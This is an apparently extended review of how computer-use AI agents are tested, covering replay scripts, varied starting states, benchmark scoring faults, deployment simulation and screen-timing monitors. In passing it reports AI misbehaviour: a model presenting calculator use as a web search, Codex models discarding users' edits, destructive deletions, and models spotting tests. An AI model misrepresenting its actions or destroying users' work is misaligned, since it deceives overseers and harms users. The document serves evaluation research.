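A short proof gives the script's score on a fully repeatable test. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the test always restores task i to the same state s₀, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Suppose also that the model solves the task with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, and that the script stores one successful attempt if there is one.

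1. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the script has something to store with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.
2. If it stored the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, replaying a₁ from s₀ leads to the same state s₁ = T(s₀, a₁) as before. Then a₂ leads to the same s₂, and so on. The final state is therefore the one that passed, and it passes again.
3. If no attempt succeeded, the script has nothing to replay and fails.

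The script's chance on task i is thus 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Averaging over all N tasks gives

expected score = (1/N) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] = pass@k

If the model solves a task with probability 0.7 and gets three recorded attempts, the script solves it with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. The script never does worse than the model on average, because (1 − p)ᵏ is at most 1 − p. With enough attempts, the script approaches a perfect score on every task the model solves at least sometimes.

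On OSWorld, the script scored far below 97.3%, although the model's average was close to 0.7. This is consistent with the formula, because extra attempts help only on tasks that the model solves some of the time. If the model always solved 70% of the tasks and never solved the rest, pass@k would stay at 0.7 for any number of attempts. If it always solved half of the tasks and solved the other half 40% of the time, its average would still be 0.7, but pass@3 would be 0.892. With only one recorded attempt per task, the script would have the same expected score as the model. D'Oro and colleagues also mention small mismatches between recording and replay, which arise because real test software isn't perfectly repeatable.

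The second step of the proof fails on a computer in daily use because the machine isn't in state s₀ the next time. For the same reason, pass@k is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to trust an agent. A programmer can generate three versions of a function and keep the one that works, but an agent's failed first attempt may have moved files or sent a message, and the second attempt starts from the state it left. An agent with p = 0.7 fails three times in ten on its first try. If the user gives it the same job on three separate days, each as favourable as the test, it succeeds on all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343.

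### How much each kind of variation matters

DigiWorld has 15 purpose-built apps, including email, banking and food delivery, and 387 task templates, such as sending an amount of money to a recipient. Its software can change four things independently. Some combinations would make no sense, such as a transfer larger than the account balance or a task that is already complete. Automatic checks discard these before any agent runs, leaving more than 3.2 million usable combinations.

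To isolate the effect of one change, D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differed in nothing else, such as the same payment from the same account and screen in a light and a dark theme. They then averaged the absolute difference in success rate over all such pairs. A value of 0.16 means that the success rate differed by 16 percentage points on average, in either direction. These are the results for Claude:

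| What changes | Example | Average difference | Lowest and highest app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the request | $50 or $200 | 0.186 | 0.083, 0.346 |
| Data in the app | 3 contacts or 50 | 0.171 | 0.073, 0.300 |
| Appearance | Light or dark theme | 0.161 | 0.051, 0.308 |
| Opening screen | Home or settings | 0.144 | 0.061, 0.246 |

Chance alone produces differences this large when each configuration gets only a few runs. Suppose the theme has no effect and the agent solves a task half the time. If a tester runs the task three times in each theme, the two measured success rates will differ by 0.31 on average. For a task that the agent solves one time in ten, they will differ by 0.15 on average. The averages in the table could therefore be largely noise, and the order of the four kinds of variation is uncertain.

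D'Oro and colleagues reach a similar view when they estimate how much of the variation is real. Using data with three runs per configuration, they estimate a true standard deviation of about 0.05 between configurations of the same task, compared with about 0.25 between different tasks in the same app. For agents that look at the screen, then, the choice of task mattered much more than its starting state. Changing the starting state ruined the blind script but had only a modest average effect on the models. An agent can still reliably go wrong in a rare configuration without changing the average much, and such a failure can be enough to lose someone's files.

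DigiWorld also varies the starting state without reproducing a live machine. It runs on a simulated phone, and the software can reset every app to a chosen state, with about ten sets of data available for each. The phone has no outside connections, so no cloud service copies the agent's changes to another device and no colleague edits a file during the run. After the agent stops, the software checks whether the records that the task called for exist or have changed. This shows whether the agent completed the task, not whether it caused damage. D'Oro and colleagues say that extending the approach to desktops would take significant engineering, because each platform needs its own way of isolating and checking programs.

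### Overlapping windows, lost connections and dark themes

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies nine everyday disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, giving 3,321 test cases. Some disturbances are present from the start, such as overlapping windows, an unusual screen resolution or a missing network connection. Others interrupt the run, such as an accidental touch that opens a menu. The table shows success rates for two versions of UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate computers.

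| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Minimised program | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| Network error | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Accidental touch | 22.5% | 14.4% |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% |

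Sun and colleagues report an average score of 18.7% for the smaller model, but that figure includes the undisturbed runs. Its average across the nine disturbances alone is 18.1%, about a quarter below its undisturbed score. The two versions also have different weak points. Accidental touches lowered the smaller model's score by less than two percentage points and the larger one's by eight.

An agent can lose points without making a mistake. The login check can require a password the agent doesn't have, and then the best the agent can do is stop and tell the user. Network errors probably lower scores only a little because many OSWorld tasks don't need the internet.

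The percentages are also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4.2% of the undisturbed tasks in this experiment, which gave agents ten steps per task, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.6% in D'Oro and colleagues' test. A newer model might close the pop-up and continue the task.

The errors are more informative than the rates. When an accidental touch opened a menu, the agent switched to the menu and abandoned the file it was creating. When a window disappeared, it assumed its last action had closed it. When the network was down, it kept trying. An agent that mistakes someone else's change for its own may try to correct it, which could be as harmful as the Codex models' tendency to discard edits the user made during a run.

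As a remedy, Sun and colleagues added a second model that inspects the computer before the task and summarises what changes during it. They also trained the acting model on disturbed runs. The average score rose from 18.7% to 22.9%, though the undisturbed score rose almost as much, from 24.2% to 27.8%. If the second model detects a problem at the start, it requests that the environment be set up again. That works in a test, but a user's laptop has no clean setup to return to, so the agent would have to report the problem and wait.

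An app's appearance and content can affect an agent's success rate even when nothing blocks the agent. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar and a messenger, with a settings file that controls their colours, fonts and text. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% in the best version of the apps to 4% in the worst. On the task of sending a message, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate ranged from 75% to 20%, and GPT-4o's from 42% to 0%.

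Kimi-VL did worst when the apps were in German or contained adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. Many people use their computers in German, but a banner designed to fool the agent is more like an attack than like anything normally found on a personal computer. The gap between the best and worst versions therefore overstates the effect of ordinary variation. The effects also differed between models. A dark theme hurt UI-TARS, which sees only the image of the screen, but didn't affect the other agents the same way.

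For three of the agents, success varied more than twice as much across app versions as within a single version. Repeating the test on only one version would have made these agents look far more dependable than they were.

*OpenApps* defines success more strictly than OSWorld. The whole state of the apps must match the intended one, so an agent that adds the milk but deletes another item fails. The success rates don't separate such side effects from unfinished tasks, but *OpenApps* also measures how often agents open an app unrelated to the task. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 3% of cases with the default apps, and in 40% to 45% when the text was long or adversarial. Opening an unrelated app isn't necessarily harmful, but it gives the agent more opportunities to do damage.

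### Computers with a history

The machines in these experiments have little history. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Linux desktop with a fictional owner, Michael Scott from the television series *The Office*. He is logged in to seventeen imitation websites, which hold about 42,000 records of his life, including 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. The records are designed to agree with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears as a room booking, two card charges, boarding passes, a calendar entry and messages to friends. The benchmark also includes some deliberate contradictions to test whether agents consult more than one source.

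The 184 tasks are based on requests people made to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In one, the user wants to send Pam $100 after checking that she is in his contacts. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 29.3%. Opus's rate fell from 66% on tasks involving one app to 36% on tasks involving seven or more.

Jang and colleagues compared models and types of task but did not run the same tasks on a desktop with fewer records, so their experiment can't show that the personal data caused the failures. Most of the failures they classified involved agents stopping early or never opening an app they needed, which also happens on empty computers.

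The scoring also reveals little about damage. A judging model is given one requirement at a time, such as a payment to Pam with a note attached, and told to ignore everything else. An agent that also cancelled a dinner reservation could still get full marks.

*MyPCBench* adds a history but doesn't vary it. Every task starts from the same snapshot with the same owner, and if the testers fix the date, the software generates byte-for-byte identical data. A blind script could therefore do well here too, to the extent that the imitation websites behave predictably. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) varies the person, using simulated users who each have a 37-attribute profile and state their own requests.

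*OSWorld 2.0* gives each task its own workspace, and some change during the run. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, but it scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original test. Much of this gap probably comes from task length, since a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task in the new test and about two minutes in the old one. The changes during the run also matter, and agents often missed information that arrived after they had started. They also spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

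But the designers still decide what each workspace contains and which messages can arrive, and the records conflict only where a task requires it. A computer someone has used for years has unplanned conflicts, such as three versions of a contract with no record of which one the client signed.

Because both tests simulate the outside world, restoring the starting state also resets the bank and the mail server. If an agent sends a hundred dollars to the wrong person, the next restore reverses the payment. This makes payments safe to test, but it also makes every effect reversible, so testers have to decide in advance which effects would be irreversible in real use and check for them before the restore.

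### Failures caused by the test machine

Sometimes an agent fails because the environment makes success impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run from the screenshots and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

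Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those cases, the agent had done what the task required and the scoring software rejected it. The other seven (4.7% of all verdicts) involved broken tasks that no agent could have completed. With so few cases, the true share of broken tasks could be from about 2% to 9%.

Two of the seven came from OSWorld. One of its tasks involves the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery, and the folder where Linux lists power supplies is empty. The same request would work on almost any laptop. The other five came from AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, where search engines had stopped working or showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

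The battery task failed because the test machine lacked something that real computers have, and the web tasks failed because the web had changed since somebody wrote them. Restoring a snapshot prevents failures from such changes, but it doesn't add what the machine lacked. Every agent therefore fails the battery task on every run, and people can easily mistake the faulty task for a hard one.

The 4.7% is a share of failed runs, not of all tasks, and it depends on how good the agents are. If 1% of a test's tasks are impossible, they account for about 1.4% of failures for an agent that solves 30% of the test and about 6% for one that solves 83.5%. As agents improve, the test machine may cause a growing share of their remaining failures. Dong and colleagues examined only failed runs, so their audit doesn't show how often agents get credit for work they did badly or for runs in which they damaged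 something else.

### Resuming recorded sessions

A developer with millions of users can start a test from what those users did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on recent conversations with an existing one. The researchers cut each conversation off after a message from the user and have the new model write the next response. Other models then check the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model is released, the researchers compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones.

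OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

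To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on real user conversations with the same model. Because the model and requests matched actual use, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. These were chats rather than desktop sessions, but the comparison is unusually direct evidence that an unrealistic environment can distort a measured rate of misbehaviour, even when the requests are real.

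Realistic testing is harder when an agent uses tools, because a single run can depend on hundreds of commands and on files that have since changed. Rerunning those commands on live systems would also be dangerous. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.5 on 120,000 recorded sessions in which its employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, and used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. If the agent lists a folder, the second model generates a plausible list of files. This second model has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to some live sources.

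At first, the judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. With all this additional information, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's own sessions this way, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

Such a test preserves the vague requests, conversation history and half-finished code that an invented task lacks. Models also seem less likely to identify it as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all the tasks from traditional coding tests. An agent that behaves more carefully when it identifies a test would therefore be less likely to change its behavior here.

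A simulated session has no real computer behind it, so a deletion removes no files and nobody can count the losses afterwards. The second model can reproduce only what the recording and the copied code contain, or what it guesses. For the developer whose mirror contained junctions, it might well have produced an ordinary folder where the real machine had links into a live project. That folder would look convincing, and the comparison with real sessions wouldn't reveal the error, because it measures whether a response is plausible, not whether it is true of that machine.

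OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive behaviour, at 0.019%, would be common enough to appear, but a disaster that requires an unusual command on an unusual computer might be too rare.

The bank Nubank makes a similar compromise, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). It tests its customer service agents with invented responses from any tool that could change something. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught faulty tool calls before release. However, the bank's engineers say the tests don't cover delays, lasting changes or side effects.

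If a test continues beyond the next response, it also needs someone to play the user. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds a simulated user from a programmer's recorded chats and lets different coding agents work with it. Some participants found that their simulated selves wrote more formally, at greater length or more completely than they did. *PersonaCUABench* cites an experiment in which 451 people took over the role of simulated customers. The simulated customers had been wordier, more polite and more complete in their opening requests than the people. More complete requests probably make agents look safer than they are, because in Jones and colleagues' study it was vague requests that led agents to delete too much.

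### The case for restored starts

If an update moves a button after one agent takes a test and before another does, nobody can tell whether the better score comes from the better agent. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), an Alibaba project in which agents rebuild existing programs, therefore gives every run an isolated machine with fixed software versions, so that the score reflects the agent's work and not differences between machines. Runs can last up to 20 hours, during which an uncontrolled machine could change. The project also evaluates each result on a fresh machine so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

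Restored machines also make it acceptable to test dangerous behaviour. No one could reasonably run Jones and colleagues' search for harmful requests on a volunteer's laptop. Tests on real computers would also expose private files to the testers, and each accident would make an irreplaceable machine unusable for further tests.

The third advantage is cost, although varied starts are cheaper than they sound. Testing all 3.2 million DigiWorld configurations would be hopeless, but D'Oro and colleagues drew a sample and needed 7,740 runs per model, which take a few hours on many machines at once. A sample is enough because its precision depends on how many starts it contains, not on how many exist. Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's true success rate across starting states of one task, and let p be its success rate from a given start. With m randomly chosen starts and r runs from each,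 the variance of the estimated success rate is

σ²/m + (average of p(1 − p))/(m · r)

Repeating runs from the same starting state shrinks only the second term. With a single starting state, the estimate stays off by about σ no matter how many times the tester repeats the run. So for a fixed number of runs, it is better to run once from each of many starting states than many times from one, unless setting up a new starting state takes a lot of work.

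Errors of this kind partly cancel in a test with many tasks, because some of OSWorld's 302 starting states will happen to be easier than usual and others harder. But adding more tasks of the same type doesn't remove errors caused by features that all the starting states share, such as a recently installed system with few files and no real owner.

A test can also combine varied and restored starts. To measure the effect of a dark theme, a tester has to change the theme and restore everything else, as D'Oro and colleagues did with their pairs. Dong and colleagues recommend the same combination for network delays and shifting layouts. The software chooses the variations at random but records the random seed, so anyone can recreate the same conditions.

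So far, testers have mostly varied things that make a task harder to finish, such as a pop-up or an unfamiliar layout. The losses that users have reported depended more on things that made a mistake more damaging, such as unsaved work in a neighbouring folder or a working token. The same paired design would suit these. A tester could ask an agent to delete an old copy of a project, once with ordinary folders inside it and once with links to valuable files elsewhere, then check whether those files still exist. The request would be the same in both versions and the screen nearly the same, so a difference in the number of lost files would show whether the agent checks where a folder leads before deleting its contents.

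## Experiments on timing and background activity

Two runs from the same snapshot can differ even if the agent does the same thing in both, because a snapshot fixes only the computer's starting state. The tests in the previous section mostly varied that state, while the tests below hold it constant. They examine what changes between an agent's screenshot and its click, and what is still changing when the tester assigns a score.

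### Why identical starts lead to different runs

The proof that a blind script can match a model assumed that an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Dropping this assumption adds a third input to the transition function:

next state = T(s, a, ε)

Here ε stands for all events during the step, other than the agent's action, that the saved machine state doesn't determine. Restoring a snapshot resets s, but ε is different every time.

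Part of ε comes from program scheduling. The operating system switches the processor between programs every few milliseconds, in an order that depends on what else the machine is doing. In a virtual machine, the order also depends on how busy the host is. If a setup script opens a browser and a spreadsheet together, the one that finishes loading last often ends up in front and receives the agent's typing.

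Network delay can also change a web page just before an agent clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area an agent was about to click. Sometimes the layout stays the same but a price refreshes or a login session expires.

After a restore, a virtual machine usually takes the current time from its host. If the snapshot is three months old, updates are three months overdue by the machine's clock, and its update programs may start downloading them during the agent's first minutes. A tester can turn these programs off before taking the snapshot, which makes the machine more predictable but less like a user's.

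On a computer in daily use, notifications appear, file syncing brings in other people's edits, and the user keeps working. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent must not attribute every change to its own actions. They add that the request can also change. A user who asked for four hundred invoices to go into one folder may write a minute later, after the agent's program has moved half of them, that last year's should stay where they were.

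The model's actions also vary between runs. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It got the same score all five times on 48 of them, but often took different steps, so the equal scores don't show that the runs had the same side effects. On a task to clean up a column of film titles, Astra succeeded in every run, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 rounds of actions. In the longest run, it entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds, while in the shortest it filled the whole column with a single formula in 40 seconds.

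Aggarwal and colleagues also changed only the speed of the computer's responses. Standard OSWorld software waits two seconds after an action before taking the next screenshot, which gives menus and dialogs time to open. However, in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found waits from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the wait, screenshots arrived 2 to 28 milliseconds after the action. In one run, Astra opened the Save As dialog, but the dialog didn't appear until the second screenshot, 5.8 seconds later. The average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds because the agent needed more rounds.

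The average score hardly changed. But an agent that sees no response may conclude that its click failed and click again. Clicking Save As twice does no harm, but clicking a button that sends a payment twice could.

### How old the screenshot is when the agent acts

An agent can also act on an outdated screenshot. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between observation and action on ten OSWorld tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 operating an Ubuntu virtual machine. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Most of the gap is the time the model takes to respond.

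Ten tasks give only a rough average. If they are a fair sample, the true mean for this one model on this one machine could be from about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. In another of Xu's experiments, on a simple checkout page, the same model's gap averaged 4.06 seconds. A run with Qwen3.6-plus had a gap of 35.2 seconds.

Newer agents often send several actions at once, which makes the gaps fewer but not necessarily shorter. In Aggarwal and colleagues' runs, Astra's model calls and related processing took about 76 seconds per task over an average of 5.9 rounds, or about 13 seconds per round, with about three actions in each. The later actions in a round also rely on a screenshot that the earlier ones may have made out of date.

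How much a gap matters depends on how often something relevant changes. Suppose relevant changes occur independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second. For N gaps with an average length of g seconds, the chance that at least one change falls into a gap is

P = 1 − e^(−λ · N · g)

Assume, purely for illustration, one relevant change every ten minutes, so λ = 1/600. With 50 gaps of 6.51 seconds, the agent spends 325.5 seconds acting on old information, and

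P = 1 − e^(−325.5/600) ≈ 0.42

Fifty gaps is realistic for a long job, since Astra needed about 43 rounds per task on *OSWorld 2.0*. The uncertainty in Xu's average alone would put P between 28% and 53%. The assumed rate of relevant changes matters far more, since P is about 9% at one change per hour and more than 99% at one per minute. None of these experiments measured the rate on people's own computers, and it surely differs between a laptop that nobody is touching and one whose owner is answering email.

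Real changes also tend to come in bursts, for example when a synchronisation program catches up after a flight. For the same average rate, bursts make a run less likely to be affected, but an affected run tends to have several changes at once. Many changes that interfere with a click do no damage, because the click lands on an empty part of the screen or the agent notices the problem in its next screenshot.

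### How often the screen changes in time to matter

Su and colleagues recorded the screen ten times a second while an agent based on the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash worked on 100 OSWorld tasks. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screenshot the agent saw but no longer valid when the software carried it out. By their measure, computed from changes on the screen, 17.4% of steps had a stale action. In another 9.6%, the agent took its next screenshot before the computer had finished responding. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, had similar rates.

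The 17.4% probably overstates how often an agent clicked the wrong thing. Su and colleagues' timing figures imply about 29 steps per task, of which about five would be stale. Yet when they added a monitoring program that cancels an action whose target has gone, it cancelled only 0.03 actions per task. It also interrupted the agent's reasoning about once every two tasks. Either the program missed most of the stale actions or, more likely, most of the changes did not affect the agent's next action. Many of the changes may have been delayed effects of the agent's own previous action, since little else happens on an OSWorld machine.

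To measure the effect of outside activity, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built OSWorld-Noisy in *ENVS*, which interrupts each of 300 OSWorld tasks once at a fixed moment. Some interruptions imitate a second person using the computer, for example by taking notes in another program or moving a window. Others are ordinary notifications and dialogs. The small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 22.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts without interruptions and 20.3% with them, a difference of about seven tasks.

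This test is mild because its rules forbid interruptions that type into windows they didn't open, touch any file that the scoring function checks, or create a problem that takes more than a few actions to fix. These rules keep every task solvable, but they also exclude cases where the user edits the document that the agent is working on, a situation that led Codex models to discard people's changes. Counting a task as solved after one success in eight attempts also hides further failures.

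In *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark with 42 kinds of disturbance, some involving timing, the disturbances made seven agents less successful and increased unsafe behaviour. They also substantially changed the sequence of actions, even in runs where the agent still completed the task. Comparing only completion rates would therefore miss part of the effect, possibly the part that matters more for side effects.

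### Looking again just before acting

The obvious remedy is to take another screenshot right before the action and compare it with the one the agent used. Xu's version runs three checks before each click:

1. It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point in the two screenshots, using a standard similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Below 0.92, it cancels the click.
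2. It counts the changed pixels on the rest of the screen and cancels if they exceed 0.2%.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and cancels if a new window has a word such as "warning" or "alert" in its title.

If a check fails, the agent has to look at the new screen and decide again. The three checks together take less than a tenth of a second because they don't use a language model. Asking a model to compare the screenshots would take about five seconds, during which the screen could change again.

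A malicious program or web page could also exploit the gap, which is the main concern for Xu and for Jiang and colleagues. Xu therefore tested the checks on changes staged during the gap. With Claude as the agent, the checks stopped the click in all 180 trials where the change was visible. In 45 trials where the change altered no pixels, they stopped it once, and only because of an unrelated browser animation.

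Changes without a visible trace also happen by accident. Suppose the agent has opened a dialog to confirm the permanent deletion of a folder. While the model is computing its next action, the synchronisation program adds a colleague's new contract to that folder. The dialog looks the same, every check passes, and the click deletes the contract. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists other things that a screenshot shows poorly or not at all, including the clipboard, unsaved edits and whether a program has frozen. On screen, a saved and an unsaved document may differ by a single character in the title bar.

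The checks can also be too sensitive. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% of the pixels is about 4,100, the area of a square icon 64 pixels wide. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without interference, but the desktop was clean, and even there, 30 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%. On a desktop with a video playing in one corner, the second check could cancel nearly every click.

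Su and colleagues independently tested Xu's checks alongside their own program. Their program is a small model with 0.8 billion parameters that continuously monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent needs is still there. It can interrupt the large model while it is reasoning, cancel an outdated action, or signal that the screen is ready. The table gives results for the larger of their two agents. The web tasks use 49 pages that change while the agent works, such as live dashboards and games.

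| Method | Stale actions, OSWorld | Success, OSWorld | Success, changing web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 17.4% | 66.3% | 39.5% |
| Xu's checks | 12.2% | 67.3% | 33.3% |
| Watching model | 8.3% | 68.0% | 44.2% |

Xu's checks made stale actions less common on OSWorld but seem to have lowered success on the changing pages. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels doesn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong, so the agent has to start over repeatedly on a live dashboard. The drop could still be due to chance, because each method had only three runs and results varied by four to five percentage points between runs. The watching model's advantage is also uncertain, since the smaller agent scored 34.7% on the web tasks both with the watching model and with no check.

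In a more direct test of cancelling, they switched off only the watching model's power to cancel actions, and the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The cancellation kept it from clicking an orange square instead.

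### Why a second look can't close the gap

Even a perfect comparison leaves a short interval between the second screenshot and the click. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an atomic operation, which would check the page and act on it in one indivisible step. A browser handles the agent's clicks like any others, and there is no standard way to freeze a page while an outside program decides what to do. Their remedy monitors the page's underlying structure as well as its layout, so it can detect some changes that aren't visible on screen. It shortens the interval from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds.

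That is a large improvement for the changes that a check can detect. If v is the share of relevant changes it detects, and the remaining interval is 0.1 seconds, the earlier formula becomes

P = 1 − e^(−λ · N · [0.1 · v + g · (1 − v)])

With the same assumed rate of one change in ten minutes and 50 gaps, a check that detected every change would lower P from 42% to less than 1%. If the check detected 80% of changes, P would be about 11%. Nearly all of that would come from changes the check can't detect, so making it faster would hardly help.

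Operating systems have dealt with the same problem for files. Jiang and colleagues describe two common solutions. A program can keep a fixed reference to the file instead of looking up its name again, or it can combine the check and the action in one system call. Linux, for example, can create a file only if the name is still free, and no other program can take the name between the check and the creation. Many web services offer a similar option that saves a change only if the record is still the version the sender read.

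An agent that works through commands or programming interfaces can use such conditional operations. In the tidying task, it could move `report.pdf` with a command that fails if a file of that name already exists at the destination, however recently that file arrived. A click at screen coordinates has no such condition. OpenAI's sample code comes closer by looking for the intended control just before clicking, and Zhou and colleagues advise tying each action to a particular window or tab. Both measures make the click less likely to reach the wrong program, but neither guarantees that what the button acts on is unchanged.

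### When the score comes before the effect

An action can also take effect after the agent has stopped. A large upload may still be running, a mail program may be holding a message for a few seconds, and a deletion may not have reached the cloud. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, argue that the end of a run settles less than testers tend to assume. They separate two conditions that a score usually takes for granted:

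- Outcome finality means that nothing still under way can change the result that the score claims to measure.
- Cross-unit separation means that one run can't affect the conditions or the result of another run that the tester counts separately.

Waiting for an upload to finish ensures that the tester scores the final result, but the uploaded file may still be there when the next run begins. Giving each run its own storage prevents that, but doesn't stop the tester from scoring the upload too early.

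Casheekar and Tangirala tested both conditions by replaying a fixed sequence of tool calls instead of using a model, so any difference in the result had to come from the testing procedure. The calls sent a small service on the same computer a request to write a value. The service confirmed the request at once but wrote the value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 50 trials for each delay.

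Only the 50 trials without a delay counted as successes when they scored immediately, but all 200 did when they waited for the write to finish. The timing of the scoring alone therefore changed the success rate from 25% to 100%. In a third procedure, they cancelled any unfinished write and confirmed the cancellation before scoring. This also gave 50 successes, but the failures in the 150 delayed trials were now final.

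The second condition used 200 pairs of runs. In 150 pairs, run A requested a delayed write, which arrived after run B had set the same stored value to its own starting value. A's write replaced that value and caused B to fail. In the other 50 pairs, A's write had no delay and finished first, so B's setup overwrote it.

B did begin with a reset, but it came before A's write had finished. A's effect disappeared in all 200 pairs when the researchers waited for the write to finish before resetting and checking the value. It also disappeared when A and B stored their values separately. Restoring a virtual machine stops any program still running inside it, but not a request that an outside server has already accepted. Such a request could affect the next run in the same way if both runs use the same account.

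The figures of 150 out of 150 and 150 out of 200 say nothing about how common these problems are. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays, made every delay longer than the time before scoring, and gave the two runs a shared value. The result was then all but certain, and the repetitions show only that the setup works reliably. In a real test, the share of runs that an immediate score gets wrong through unfinished work would be roughly

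share wrong = u · P(D > w)

where u is the share of runs that end with an unfinished operation that will change the result, D is the time that operation still needs, and w is how long the tester waits before scoring. The experiment set u to 1 for the delayed trials and w to almost 0. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, w was 20 seconds, so a delay of 250 milliseconds would have made no difference. A long upload or an email scheduled for the evening still would.

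Runs have affected each other in at least one reported case. Casheekar and Tangirala cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found during cyber tests that an agent had left instructions and files that later runs discovered and used. If that happens, a tester cannot multiply success rates as if the runs were independent.

### What ten tests say about unfinished work

Casheekar and Tangirala then read the public papers and documentation of ten agent tests to see whether a reader could check either condition. WebArena and WorkArena use websites, OSWorld uses a desktop, and TheAgentCompany uses a simulated workplace. SWE-bench covers programming, RE-Bench covers AI research, and Cybench covers hacking exercises. τ-bench and ToolSandbox use simulated tools, and AgentCanary tests security. "Partial" means that the documentation gives a rule but does not fully describe its scope or the evidence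 for it.

| Test | What happens to unfinished work | Reset, or deliberate retention, of state | Evidence that runs are separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| WorkArena | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| OSWorld | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
| TheAgentCompany | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| RE-Bench | Not reported | Partial | Partial |
| Cybench | Not reported | Explicit | Partial |
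| SWE-bench | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |
| AgentCanary | Partial | Explicit | Explicit |
| τ-bench | Not applicable | Explicit | Explicit |
| ToolSandbox | Not applicable | Explicit | Partial |

Eight of the ten benchmarks document how they reset the environment or why they keep it. Six don't document what happens to work still running when the agent stops. τ-bench and ToolSandbox leave no such work running, because their simulated tools finish each change before returning an answer. OSWorld is typical of the rest. Its documentation clearly describes how the software restores the virtual machine, but it doesn't cover programs still running at scoring time or services outside the machine.

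Only one reviewer did the coding, so a second might move some entries between "partial" and "explicit". The researchers chose the ten tests to cover different ways effects can outlast a run, so the counts don't apply to agent tests in general. A test may well have an undocumented wait for unfinished work, as the 20-second pause in Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs suggests, so a gap in the documentation doesn't establish a fault in the software.

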